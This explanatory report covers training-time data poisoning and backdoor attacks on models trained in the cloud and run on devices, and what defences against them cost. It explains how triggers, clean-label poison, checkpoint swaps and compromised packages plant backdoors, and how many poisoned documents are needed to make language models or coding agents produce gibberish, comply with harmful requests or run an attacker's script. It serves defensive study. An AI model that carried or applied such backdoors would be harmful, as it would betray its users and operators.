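# Defences against training-time poisoning of cloud-trained models, and what they cost when the model runs on small devices

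## What is poisoning, and where can it enter a model trained in the cloud and run on a device?

Training-time poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data, code or saved models that a developer uses to build a machine learning model. The attacker wants the model to fail or to respond to a hidden signal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when the target was a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and 2008, when the target was spam filtering.

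Developers have become more exposed to poisoning since then, because few make a model entirely from their own materials. They take images from the web, start from a model somebody else published, and rent machines for training. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the drawback of this convenience as a loss of control over training.

Many of these models run on edge devices, such as phones, cameras and industrial sensors, which are near the user or sensor and have limited memory, power and computing capacity. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) add in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that such devices may run on batteries, lose their connection, miss security patches and be physically accessible to attackers. A defence that runs easily in a data centre may need more memory, power or computing capacity than an edge device has.

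### How a model learns, and what an attacker can change

An image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and combines them with its own stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a score for each possible class. Running one input through the model is called a forward pass, and it is the basic unit for measuring the resources a model uses once it is deployed.

At first the weights are random and the scores worthless. Training improves them by example. The training program takes a photograph x with its correct label y, computes the scores f(x), and measures how wrong they are with a loss function L. It then works out, for each weight, which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

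w ← w − η · ∇L(f(x), y)

Here w is the weights, η is the size of the step and ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The program repeats this many times over the whole collection of photographs. Now and then it saves the weights to a file called a checkpoint. Another developer can train a checkpoint further or put it straight onto a device.

The update rule does not check whether labels are correct. If enough photographs of people with a yellow square on their jackets are labelled "dog", training adjusts the weights until the model treats a yellow square as evidence of a dog. An attacker can tamper with the photographs, the labels, the starting weights, or the program that applies the update. Vassilev and colleagues list the same targets for training-stage attacks.

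Unlike poisoning, evasion happens after training. The attacker leaves the weights alone and alters an input to the finished model, for instance by adding faint noise that leads to a wrong output, so the attack relies on weaknesses the model already has. A poisoner can choose a signal first and have the model learn it. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that the signal can therefore be an ordinary object that still works from different angles and in different light.

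The hidden behaviour that results is a backdoor. It appears only under a condition that the attacker chose, and the pattern or condition that activates it is the trigger. Three numbers describe such an attack:

- Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unmanipulated inputs that the model handles correctly.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.
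- Poisoning rate is the number of poisoned examples as a share of all training examples.

A capable attacker keeps clean accuracy high while raising the attack success rate. Gao and colleagues recount an early experiment in which a small square in the corner of images of handwritten digits gave an attack success rate above 99% without harming performance on ordinary digits. Developers normally test a model on examples they held back from training, which do not contain the trigger. The test therefore measures only clean accuracy, and a backdoored model can pass it as easily as a sound one.

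### From the first photograph to the camera on the wall

Suppose a company sells battery-powered security cameras. Each camera sorts whatever passes in front of it into one of a hundred classes, such as person, van or dog, and alerts its owner when it detects a person. The company is invented, but the incidents described below are real.

It begins by collecting a million photographs from public datasets and the open web. Anyone who controls a page that the collecting software visits can add corrupted images, and control of a page can pass to someone else. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a 2023 conference talk on this weakness. Large datasets are sometimes spread across many web domains. When a domain expires, an attacker can buy it and serve altered images to every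 developer who still downloads from it. *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a summary of US National Security Agency guidance by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, also lists expired domains and web-crawled images as ways for corrupted data to reach a training pipeline.

The company next buys labels from a contractor, where a dishonest employee, or an outsider with a stolen login, can mislabel any picture they like. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) raises the same worry about outside contractors who supply training data for language models. Checking the labels won't catch every attack, since some alter the picture and leave its label correct.

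Training from random weights is expensive, so the company downloads a base checkpoint that someone else trained on a far larger collection. This practice is called transfer learning. Gao and colleagues divide such a model into a feature extractor, which turns an image into general visual features, and a few final layers, which assign it a class based on those features. The company replaces the final layers and keeps most or all of the extractor, along with any backdoor inside it.

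The checkpoint's publisher could have planted that backdoor, as could anyone able to put a different file under the same name. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, showed that such a swap can be easy. When an author deletes an account on Hugging Face, a public repository of models, anyone can register the account name. The researchers registered abandoned names, uploaded their own models under the old titles, and found that cloud platforms run by Google and Microsoft would deploy the replacements. These models contained ordinary malicious code that gave the researchers access to the machine running them, but an attacker could have distributed a checkpoint with poisoned weights the same way. Google began daily scans for orphaned models after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025. The danger extends beyond cameras. *Trained to betray* (Minnich,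 Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as two ways for an attacker to run malicious code through an AI coding agent.

The company also needs training software, most of it free and written by strangers. In December 2024 attackers compromised the build process of ultralytics, a Python package for a family of object-detection models called YOLO. According to *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) from PyPI, the Python package index, the attackers first tampered with a cache that the project used to build its releases, and later published more bad versions with an access token that nobody had revoked. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, records that the added code mined cryptocurrency whenever a user created a YOLO model, and that it never appeared in the project's public source repository. Reading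 the published source would therefore not have revealed it. With the same access, the attackers could have changed how the software trains models. Gao and colleagues consider poisoned code the route that requires the least from an attacker, who doesn't need to see the victim's data or model, and the one that could reach the most victims.

Poisoning can also enter through the rented machines, which the provider's staff and sometimes other customers can reach. Reese and colleagues cite work by the security firm Wiz, whose researchers broke through the separation between customers on SAP's AI platform and found similar weaknesses at Hugging Face. Reese and colleagues also mention press accounts of a ByteDance intern who allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code.

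On these machines the company fine-tunes the base checkpoint, training it further on its own photographs. The company's engineers could corrupt this step, and any poisoned photographs or labels take effect here. *Malice in Agentland* (2025), a study of AI agents, treats a backdoored base model as a separate threat because later fine-tuning on clean data may not remove the backdoor.

The trained model is too large for the camera, so it must be compressed. Developers train and usually test at full precision, storing each number in 32 or 16 bits. Quantisation stores the numbers in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4, to save memory and time. Distillation trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. Anyone who writes or runs the compression tool, or supplies the examples it needs, can tamper with the model at this step, and the compressed model is no longer the one the company tested.

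While the model is being delivered, anyone who controls the update server or a relay between it and the camera could also tamper with the model. Dang and colleagues single out gateways, the local hubs that connect groups of devices to the cloud, as attractive places to swap one model for another.

Once the cameras are in use, they send difficult images back, and the company releases a retrained model every month. Its customers and anyone who walks past a camera now contribute to the training data. Reese and colleagues describe attackers who tried to shift Gmail's spam filter gradually this way. Some companies also let the devices do part of the training, using a method called federated learning, in which each device keeps its data and sends back changes to the weights. The server cannot see the data, and Gao and colleagues warn that very few compromised participants can be enough to plant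 a backdoor.

Attacks using hidden triggers seem to be rare so far. Reese and colleagues ran the programme's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. As of January 2026, they knew of no hidden triggers in the wild. These findings are only weakly reassuring, because the same report describes detection in large language models as an unsolved problem. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than a hundred papers, says poisoning already happens in practice, but its examples are cruder than hidden triggers: users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be offensive, and extremists mislabelled pictures to skew Google's image search.

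### What the operator controls

The operator, the company that builds and releases the model, can apply only the defences it has the materials for. For example, it cannot filter out poisoned photographs if it never receives the photographs. Li and colleagues distinguish three situations according to which materials the operator has.

An operator that trains on untrusted data cannot ensure that its sources are honest, but it can inspect and drop examples, change the training procedure and examine the trained model. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) assumes a defender of this kind, who has full control over training but has no additional samples and does not know whether the data is poisoned.

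An operator that pays a service to train a model sends its data and gets the trained model back. It knows what data it sent, but not what the service used in training. It can measure clean accuracy on its own examples, but a malicious service will expect this and keep clean accuracy high. The service can also train the model to evade known defences.

An operator that downloads a finished model has the weights and perhaps a description of where they came from. TrojAI concentrated on this case because so many organisations get their models from vendors and public repositories. If the supplier keeps the weights on its own servers or ships them in a sealed module, the operator can examine only the model's outputs.

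| What the operator can see | Training data | Training run | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It trains on untrusted data | All of it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It pays a service to train | What it sent, with no proof of what the service used | No | Yes, if the service hands over the file | Yes |
| It downloads a finished model | Rarely | No | Yes | Yes |
| Its supplier withholds the weights | No | No | No | Yes |

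Li and colleagues observe that a defence built for someone who has only the finished model also works for someone who ran the training, but the reverse does not hold.

Real operators rarely fit a single row. The camera company trains on untrusted data and also starts from a downloaded checkpoint, so it controls the later training but knows little about the earlier training. Renting machines puts it between training the model itself and paying a service to do it, because its engineers run their own code but have to trust the provider not to interfere. The camera's owner usually has access only to the model's outputs.

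In all of these situations, many defences also need a clean reference set, a small collection of examples that the defender has good reason to trust. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024) assumes full access to the suspect model and clean data amounting to about 1% of the training set. For the camera company, that would be 10,000 photographs. A trusted employee who spent ten seconds on each would need about 28 hours to check them, and would also need some way of knowing that the pictures themselves were sound.

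### How to count the cost

A defence can require computation at three points. There may be a one-off cost at training, F, such as filtering the data or training an extra model. There may be a cost S for each released version, which the operator pays V times. And there may be a cost q for each query, paid on every device every time the model handles an input, Q times in all. The total is

F + V·S + Q·q

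A defence's extra memory, lost clean accuracy and need for trusted data do not fit into this sum. The extra memory may rule a defence out, however little computation it needs. Lost clean accuracy affects honest users: if a million cameras each classify 1,000 images a day, a drop of a tenth of a percentage point means a million more mistakes a day. Trusted data takes people's time. Dang and colleagues recommend that evaluations also report latency, communication and energy, because a check that finishes too late or drains a battery is of little use on a device.

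In return, the operator usually gets a lower attack success rate, measured against attacks that researchers have already tried. A few defences come with a proof that the prediction on a given input will not change if an attacker adds or removes up to a certain number of training examples. That number, called the certified radius, measures the strength of the defence. Li and colleagues caution that defences with proofs generally perform worse in practice than those without, since real conditions seldom meet the assumptions behind the proof.

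In this worked example of the sum for the camera company, all figures are assumed and the unit is one forward pass of the camera's model. A million cameras each processing 1,000 images a day give Q = 365 billion queries a year, and monthly releases give V = 12.

Reese and colleagues report that the most successful detectors in TrojAI's later rounds worked backwards from the model to a possible trigger, and that these needed far more computation than statistical analysis of the weights. Such a detector might run a separate search for each of the hundred classes, looking for a pattern that makes the model assign images to that class. If each search takes 1,000 steps on 100 images, and each step takes as much computation as three forward passes per image (a common rule of thumb for computing the scores and then the direction of change), checking one version of the model takes the equivalent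 of 100 × 1,000 × 100 × 3 = 30 million forward passes.

The light check runs on the camera and adds just 1% to the work of classifying each image.

| Defence | Calculation | Forward passes in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Extra model trained once, before the first release (F) | 1 million images × 100 rounds × 3 | 300 million |
| Heavy check in the cloud on every version (V·S) | 12 × 30 million | 360 million |
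| Light check on every image (Q·q) | 365 billion × 0.01 | 3.65 billion |
| Second forward pass on every image (Q·q) | 365 billion × 1 | 365 billion |

At a million cameras, the heavy check in the cloud costs about a tenth as much as the light check on the cameras. Even with the extra model, the cloud defences cost less than a fifth as much as the light check. This advantage depends on the number of cameras sold, because the cloud cost is fixed while the cost of the light check grows with each camera. With these figures, the two checks cost the same at roughly 99,000 cameras, and at 1,000 cameras the heavy check costs about a hundred times as much as the light one. The result also depends heavily on the assumptions. A detector that needed ten times as many steps would eliminate the heavy check's advantage even at a million cameras.

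The total also doesn't show how the computation is divided between the company and the camera owners. The company supplies all the computation for a check in the cloud. The light check needs much more in total, but spreads it over a million owners, none of whom would notice ten extra forward passes per camera per day. A second forward pass on every image would matter more, because it doubles the computation for classification on a battery-powered device.

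Cloud checks and on-device checks cannot simply replace each other. Gao and colleagues also describe attackers tampering with weights in a device's memory after release, and an earlier inspection in the cloud cannot detect that. A check on the camera at least runs where the trigger eventually has to appear.

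## How do poisoning attacks work, and how much poison do they need?

An attacker who can corrupt training data has to decide what the finished model should get wrong. That choice affects how much poison the attack needs and whether the developer's ordinary tests will catch it.

### What the attacker wants to change

The crudest aim is to make the model worse at everything. If an attacker scrambles the labels on enough of the camera company's photographs, the model learns every class less well and clean accuracy falls. For this kind of attack, the poisoning rate matters. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes the effect in language models using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If ε is the poisoning rate, perplexity on clean text rises by a proportion of roughly

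Δ(ε) ≈ C · ε^a

C and a vary with the model's size and how long it has trained. This kind of attack is hard to hide because it worsens the model's performance on the ordinary inputs that developers test.

A targeted attack changes the model's output on one chosen input. For example, a burglar might want the camera to classify a particular van as a dog. The burglar does not have to alter the van afterwards, and clean accuracy hardly changes because that van is not in the company's test set. But the burglar must have photographed the van beforehand, and the attack does not work on any other van.

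A backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor with two functions. The function τ adds the trigger to an input, and π replaces the correct output with the one the attacker wants. The attacker turns some ordinary training pairs (x, y) into poisoned pairs (τ(x), π(y)) and mixes them with the rest. For the camera, τ might add a yellow square to a jacket and π might change "person" to "dog". In a language model, τ might insert a phrase into a document and π might replace the text that follows. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) compares the result to a learned conditional instruction, and notes that safety training has failed to remove some backdoors. The condition can also be something outside the input, since some backdoors stay dormant until somebody quantises the model.

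Clean-label attacks leave every label correct, so someone checking the labels won't find an obvious mistake such as a photograph of a person labelled "dog". In 2018 Ali Shafahi and colleagues showed how this works for a targeted attack on an image classifier. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a van as a dog. The attacker slightly changes the pixels of a dog photograph until the model's feature extractor produces almost the same features for it as for the van. The altered picture still looks like a dog to a person, so the label "dog" is correct. Training on it then teaches the final layers to associate those features with "dog", and the model classifies the van as a dog too. With a fixed, pretrained extractor, a single altered picture could be enough. The attacker needs a good idea of which extractor the victim will use, but that is easy to guess when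 the victim starts from a popular public checkpoint.

Clean-label backdoors work similarly. The attacker adds the trigger only to pictures that really belong to the target class, and weakens the pictures' natural features so that the model learns to rely on the trigger instead.

### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

In principle, an attacker would look for the best possible poison. Let D be the clean data, P the poisoned examples, and A a score that is low when the model does what the attacker wants. The attacker's problem is

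minimise A(w*(P)) over P, where w*(P) is the w that minimises L(w; D ∪ P)

In the inner problem, the victim trains the model to find the weights w* with the lowest loss L on the combined data. In the outer problem, the attacker searches for the set P that makes those weights most useful to the attacker. For a backdoor, A would usually combine the error on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's chosen answer, with the error on clean inputs, so that the attack works and stays hidden.

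Solving this exactly is impractical, because every candidate P requires a new training run. Training the camera company's model once takes about 300 million forward passes under the assumptions used earlier. Trying a thousand candidates would take 300 billion, about as many as the fleet of a million cameras performs in ten months of classification. The attacker could avoid trial and error by calculating how each poisoned pixel affects the final weights, but would have to trace that effect back through every step of training. A neural network can also end up with many different sets of weights that fit the data about equally well, so there is no single w* to aim at. And an outsider usually doesn't know D or the training settings.

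Attackers therefore use approximations. Some simulate only a few training steps. Others look for poison that pushes the weights in the same direction as training directly on the attacker's goal would, or match features as Shafahi's team did. The approach that needs the least computation skips the outer problem. The attacker picks a trigger by hand, stamps it on some examples and changes their labels, and the model learns to link the trigger to the new labels during training.

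BadNets, which Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg of New York University published in 2017, worked this way and became the standard early case. The handwritten-digit experiment with a square in the corner is from this paper. Gu and his colleagues were concerned with outsourced training. They built a traffic-sign detector that worked normally except that it took a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. They also retrained a backdoored network for US signs to recognise Swedish ones, and found that the trigger still lowered its accuracy by about 25% on average. A dishonest training service can use as many poisoned examples as it likes, but the amount needed is a much more serious constraint for an outsider who can only slip material into somebody else's data.

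### The 250-document result

Until recently, researchers usually expressed the amount of poison an attack needs as a share of the training data. This seemed to favour the developers of large models, because an attack that needs to poison 0.1% of the data requires ten times as much poison when the dataset is ten times as large. In October 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested the assumption that the required share stays fixed in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

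The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, using about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they tried 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

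Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger. To test it, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was noticeably worse by then.

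With 250 documents the attack worked at every size, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. With 100 it didn't work. The poison was a tiny part of what the largest model read:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 13 billion parameters × 20 tokens = 260 billion training tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

The same 250 documents were 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model at the standard amount of data. The two models' poisoning rates differed by a factor of more than 20, with little effect on the outcome.

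Souly and colleagues also resumed training a public 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the rate. Packing many poisoned examples into the same training batch made each one less effective. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive weight updates on poisoned data, and putting more poisoned examples in each batch provides fewer such updates for the same total number of examples.

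Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, so that it would comply with harmful requests when they included a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. When they taught GPT-3.5-turbo the language switch through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, an attack success rate above 80% took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes they tried. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. A formula fitted to these runs, with β poisoned examples in a dataset of n, was

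attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to this formula, an attacker facing a hundred times as much data needs only a few more poisoned examples. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well. Training settings also mattered. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate (the step size η) sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

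Some of the backdoors faded when training continued on clean data. The German switch weakened slowly during further pretraining. Its rate of decline depended on how the poison had been mixed in, but the experiments did not establish why. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, training on about 100,000 more clean examples brought the attack success rate close to zero. An attacker therefore has an advantage if the poisoned documents appear late in training, although an outsider can't normally control their position.

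The pretraining experiments tested simple behaviours, producing gibberish and changing language, without the realistic post-training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The largest models tested had 13 billion parameters. Up to that size, the results support treating the number of poisoned documents needed as roughly constant, but the figure of 250 applies to one particular behaviour.

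### Harder behaviours need more poison

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. A command-line agent is a language model that operates a computer by typing commands. They placed poison only in the pretraining text, which totalled 100 billion tokens, then post-trained each model on clean data before testing it.

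With 2,500 poisoned documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the largest model issued the attacker's command on 1.4% of triggered prompts. That is slightly more poisoned text than Souly's team needed for gibberish. The 1.4% comes from a single training run and overstates how often one attempt works, because it counts a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. This comparison can't separate the effect of the harder behaviour from that of the post-training, but 250 documents are clearly not enough for every backdoor.

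The attack became much stronger when Hu and colleagues raised the poisoning rate to 0.1% and replaced the trigger, a rare string of characters, with ordinary file paths containing a company's name. Such paths could turn up in a user's own request. The success rate, again over 32 attempts, was 92.7% when the poisoned documents stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software fix. It was only 3.2% at the same poisoning rate when the documents were transcripts that showed an assistant obeying the trigger.

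Syros and colleagues poisoned the fine-tuning of coding agents with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, starting from about 2,400 clean examples. With up to 240 poisoned examples, the backdoor never worked on software projects unlike those in training. With 600 it worked in 33% to 63% of trials, depending on the model and the attack, and with 1,200 it worked in 84% to 95%. Since they also added a matching clean example for every poisoned one, those 1,200 made up a quarter of the training examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports a similar number, about a thousand examples, for training an open-weight agent to make a hidden tool call. Neither result shows whether the number or the share of poisoned examples matters more for agents, because that would require also varying the amount of clean data.

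The attack in *Kerkoporta* also depended heavily on the design of the poisoned examples, which included written reasoning in which the model acknowledged the trigger. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar projects dropped to 1% or less, even with 1,200 examples.

| Study | Behaviour | Amount of poison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | Worked at every size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters |
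| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Switch to German | 50 to 90 examples | Above 80% |
| Hu and colleagues, rare trigger | Run an attacker's script | 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens | 1.4% of prompts, over 32 attempts |
| Hu and colleagues, ordinary file paths | Run an attacker's script | 0.1% of tokens, about 100 million | 92.7% of prompts, over 32 attempts |
| Syros and colleagues, fine-tuning | Run an attacker's command | About 1,200 examples | 84% to 95% on unfamiliar projects |

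Poison can also work without a trigger, by teaching a model false claims about a subject. Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2025 that replacing 0.001% of a language model's training tokens with medical misinformation made it more likely to produce harmful medical statements. That is about six times the share of poison in the training data of Souly's largest model, but still far too little for anyone to notice by reading samples of the data. The corrupted models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks.

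### Does this apply to the small models on devices?

Souly's team did not test image or sensor models, and studies of those usually poison 1% or more of the data. Compared with 0.00016%, this makes small models look much harder to poison, but much of the difference comes from dataset size. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures often used in these experiments, has 50,000 training images, so poisoning 1% of them means poisoning 500 images. That is the same order of magnitude as 250 documents.

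Small numbers of poisoned examples have also been enough in some image studies. In 2017 Xinyun Chen and colleagues planted backdoors in face-recognition models with about 50 poisoned examples. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and Andreas Terzis backdoored a model trained on captioned images by poisoning 300 of the 3 million images. If the camera company's model behaved the same way, a few hundred poisoned photographs among its million could be enough. With 250 poisoned photographs, the poisoning rate would be 0.025%, and a random sample of 10,000 would contain two or three of them.

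Image models could need fewer or more poisoned examples than language models. They might need fewer because they typically train on the same data many times. Over 100 rounds, 250 poisoned photographs produce 25,000 exposures, while a language model may train on each document just once. They might need more because a trigger phrase is the same every time, whereas a yellow square on a jacket looks different at dusk, at an angle or half hidden by a bag. A backdoor that has to work in the street probably needs more varied examples than one that only has to work on a digitally edited test image.

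The evidence on model size is also mixed. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues with file-path triggers, smaller models were harder to poison. The success rate was 13.1% at 600 million parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite when they trained models to prefer one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the poison's effect, and a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. The two studies used different behaviours and post-training, so neither shows what happens in a small vision model.

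Even if an attack on a sensor model needs 250 poisoned examples, that may not protect the operator much. If a company trains a fall detector on 5,000 movement recordings, 250 of them are 5% of the data, and a single contributor might supply that many. Until somebody has measured how many poisoned examples an attack on a given kind of small model needs, its operator should probably plan for tens or hundreds, and should not be reassured by the 1% in published experiments.

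### How an outsider gets poison into the data

One of the two routes Carlini and colleagues examined in their 2023 work on poisoning web-scale datasets is to buy expired domains, as described earlier. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats from generative AI, puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images with captions, at about $60. That would be about 40,000 images, far more than the few hundred in the experiments above.

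The other route is to time malicious edits to Wikipedia. The site publishes copies of its text on a predictable schedule, and many developers train on those copies. An edit made just before a copy is taken can end up in the training data even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. Carlini's team estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

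Wikipedia is a small part of most modern training collections, however. Graf and colleagues looked at public comment sections, which are spread over the whole web, and asked how often a malicious comment would get as far as the training data. To avoid harming real sites, they inserted their comments into stored copies of web pages and ran these through the same sort of text extraction and filtering that developers use. The chance of success is a product of three probabilities:

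0.034 (the page has comments) × 0.719 (the text extractor keeps the comment) × 0.055 (the page passes the filters) ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of attempts on randomly chosen pages would succeed. Getting 250 poisoned pages into the data would take about 190,000 attempts, which is feasible with automated posting. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would need about 6,300. Both figures hold only if the site accepts the comment and the crawler, the program that collects pages for the dataset, later visits the page.

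This experiment probably also makes the attack look too easy, because its comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the total amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need more than thirty times as many comments. The type of poison also matters. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of false claims about companies. Rewriting would therefore largely stop the attack for which 250 documents are known to suffice. Poisoning through online advertisements failed altogether, because the text that crawlers extract does not include the advertisements' content.

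Someone who publishes a checkpoint doesn't face these obstacles. In *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with the November 2026 Microsoft study of coding agents by Minnich and colleagues, planting the backdoor took one data-centre graphics processor. A further round of training on coding tasks then recovered much of the performance lost to the poisoning. The smaller model ended up scoring higher than the clean original on one of two coding benchmarks, so a user comparing scores might prefer the poisoned version. A French news report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes a researcher who put a backdoor into an open-weight model for less than $100.

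An attacker who has the model's weights may not need any poisoned data. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a technique that backdoors a capable agent by editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units inside the network. Pogorelec (2026) identifies the technique as Lazarus in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*. It requires no retraining, so limiting the amount of poisoned data does not protect against it.

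### Demonstrations and attacks in the wild

In all the backdoor experiments above, researchers attacked models they had trained, downloaded or rented for the purpose. The results show that the attacks are possible and roughly what they require, but not that anybody is carrying them out.

Confirmed attacks on real systems have either been cruder, as when users taught Tay to be offensive, or used ordinary malicious software. In November 2026, for example, somebody put two malicious versions of Microsoft's agent-framework package on PyPI. These versions stole login credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's build service as soon as Python started (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer*). The attack did not corrupt a model, although the headline calls the releases "poisoned". Stolen cloud credentials could give an attacker access to training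 data or checkpoints later.

Propaganda is harder to classify. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by a pro-Russian network of websites known as Pravda, and found that they repeated the claims about a third of the time. Chatbots also search the web while answering, so an audit of their answers can't distinguish falsehoods learned in training from those the chatbot had just read online.

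TrojAI's searches of public model repositories, described earlier, are some of the only direct evidence on hidden triggers. They covered a limited set of models and ended before the agent attacks of autumn 2026 were public. A well-made backdoor produces no symptoms until the attacker uses it, and even then the victim may mistake the failure for an ordinary model error. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems in general, adds that victims are reluctant to admit a compromise and attackers have no reason to advertise one, so the most successful operations may be the ones nobody hears about. This doesn't show that hidden attacks exist, since the same reasoning would apply if there were none. With so few searches and no reliable count of incidents, nobody can give a meaningful estimate of how often poisoning happens.

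## Can poisoned examples be found and removed before training?

An operator with direct access to its training data can remove poisoned examples before training a model. A million photographs are too many to inspect by hand, so researchers have developed filters that score each example by how suspicious it looks and discard those with the highest scores. These filters can miss poisoned examples and discard clean ones.

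Most image filters compare the features that a neural network extracts from each image, which are similar for images that the network treats alike. They do not compare pixels directly because two photographs of the same dog can differ in almost every pixel, while a trigger may change only a few.

### Nearest-neighbour and distance tests

Deep k-NN, which Peri and colleagues published in 2020, compares each training example with the k others whose features are closest to its own, and discards it if its label differs from the most common label among them. This suits the clean-label attack on the van described earlier. The altered dog photograph has features like the van's, so its neighbours are probably labelled "van", in which case the filter discards the photograph because it is labelled "dog".

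Deep k-NN catches only some of this poison. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) tested it on CIFAR-10 against three targeted clean-label attacks with 500 poisoned images each, and it found between 19 and 219 of them on average. It should catch even less of a clean-label backdoor's poison, because the poisoned pictures really belong to the target class and most of their neighbours have the same label.

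Some distance tests target a single attack. Beta Poisoning is designed to lower the accuracy of classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary. The attacker blends several genuine images of one class, adjusts the blend until it is as typical of that class as possible, and gives it the other class's label. In *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) noticed that these blends lie unusually close together, near the centre of the class they imitate.

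Their most successful tests use this directly. One flags an example if its average distance to its neighbours is below a threshold, and the other flags it if it is too close to the centre of the opposite class. Both found all the poison on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 without a false alarm. A third test, which grouped examples by their distance from that centre, did almost as well. A fourth compared the most common label among an example's neighbours with the most common label among twice as many neighbours. It found nearly all the poison, but 45% of the MNIST images it flagged were clean.

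These conditions strongly favoured the defender. There were only two classes, 20% of the data was poisoned, and the researchers chose the thresholds that gave the best results, which requires knowing which examples are poisoned. No attacker tried to avoid the tests. The neighbour-distance test also counted a tenth of the dataset as neighbours. For the camera company that would be 100,000 photographs, and 250 poisoned ones among them would hardly change the average distance.

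### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) first train a model on the suspect data. They then run every training example through it and record the outputs of its last hidden layer, called activations. For each class, they compress the activations to ten numbers per example and sort the examples into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm.

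The method works because a backdoored model can give two images the same label for different reasons. It may classify one as a dog because of its ears and fur, and another as a dog because it shows a person wearing a yellow square. The model's activations reflect this difference. When Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of each class of handwritten digits, clustering the activations sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels.

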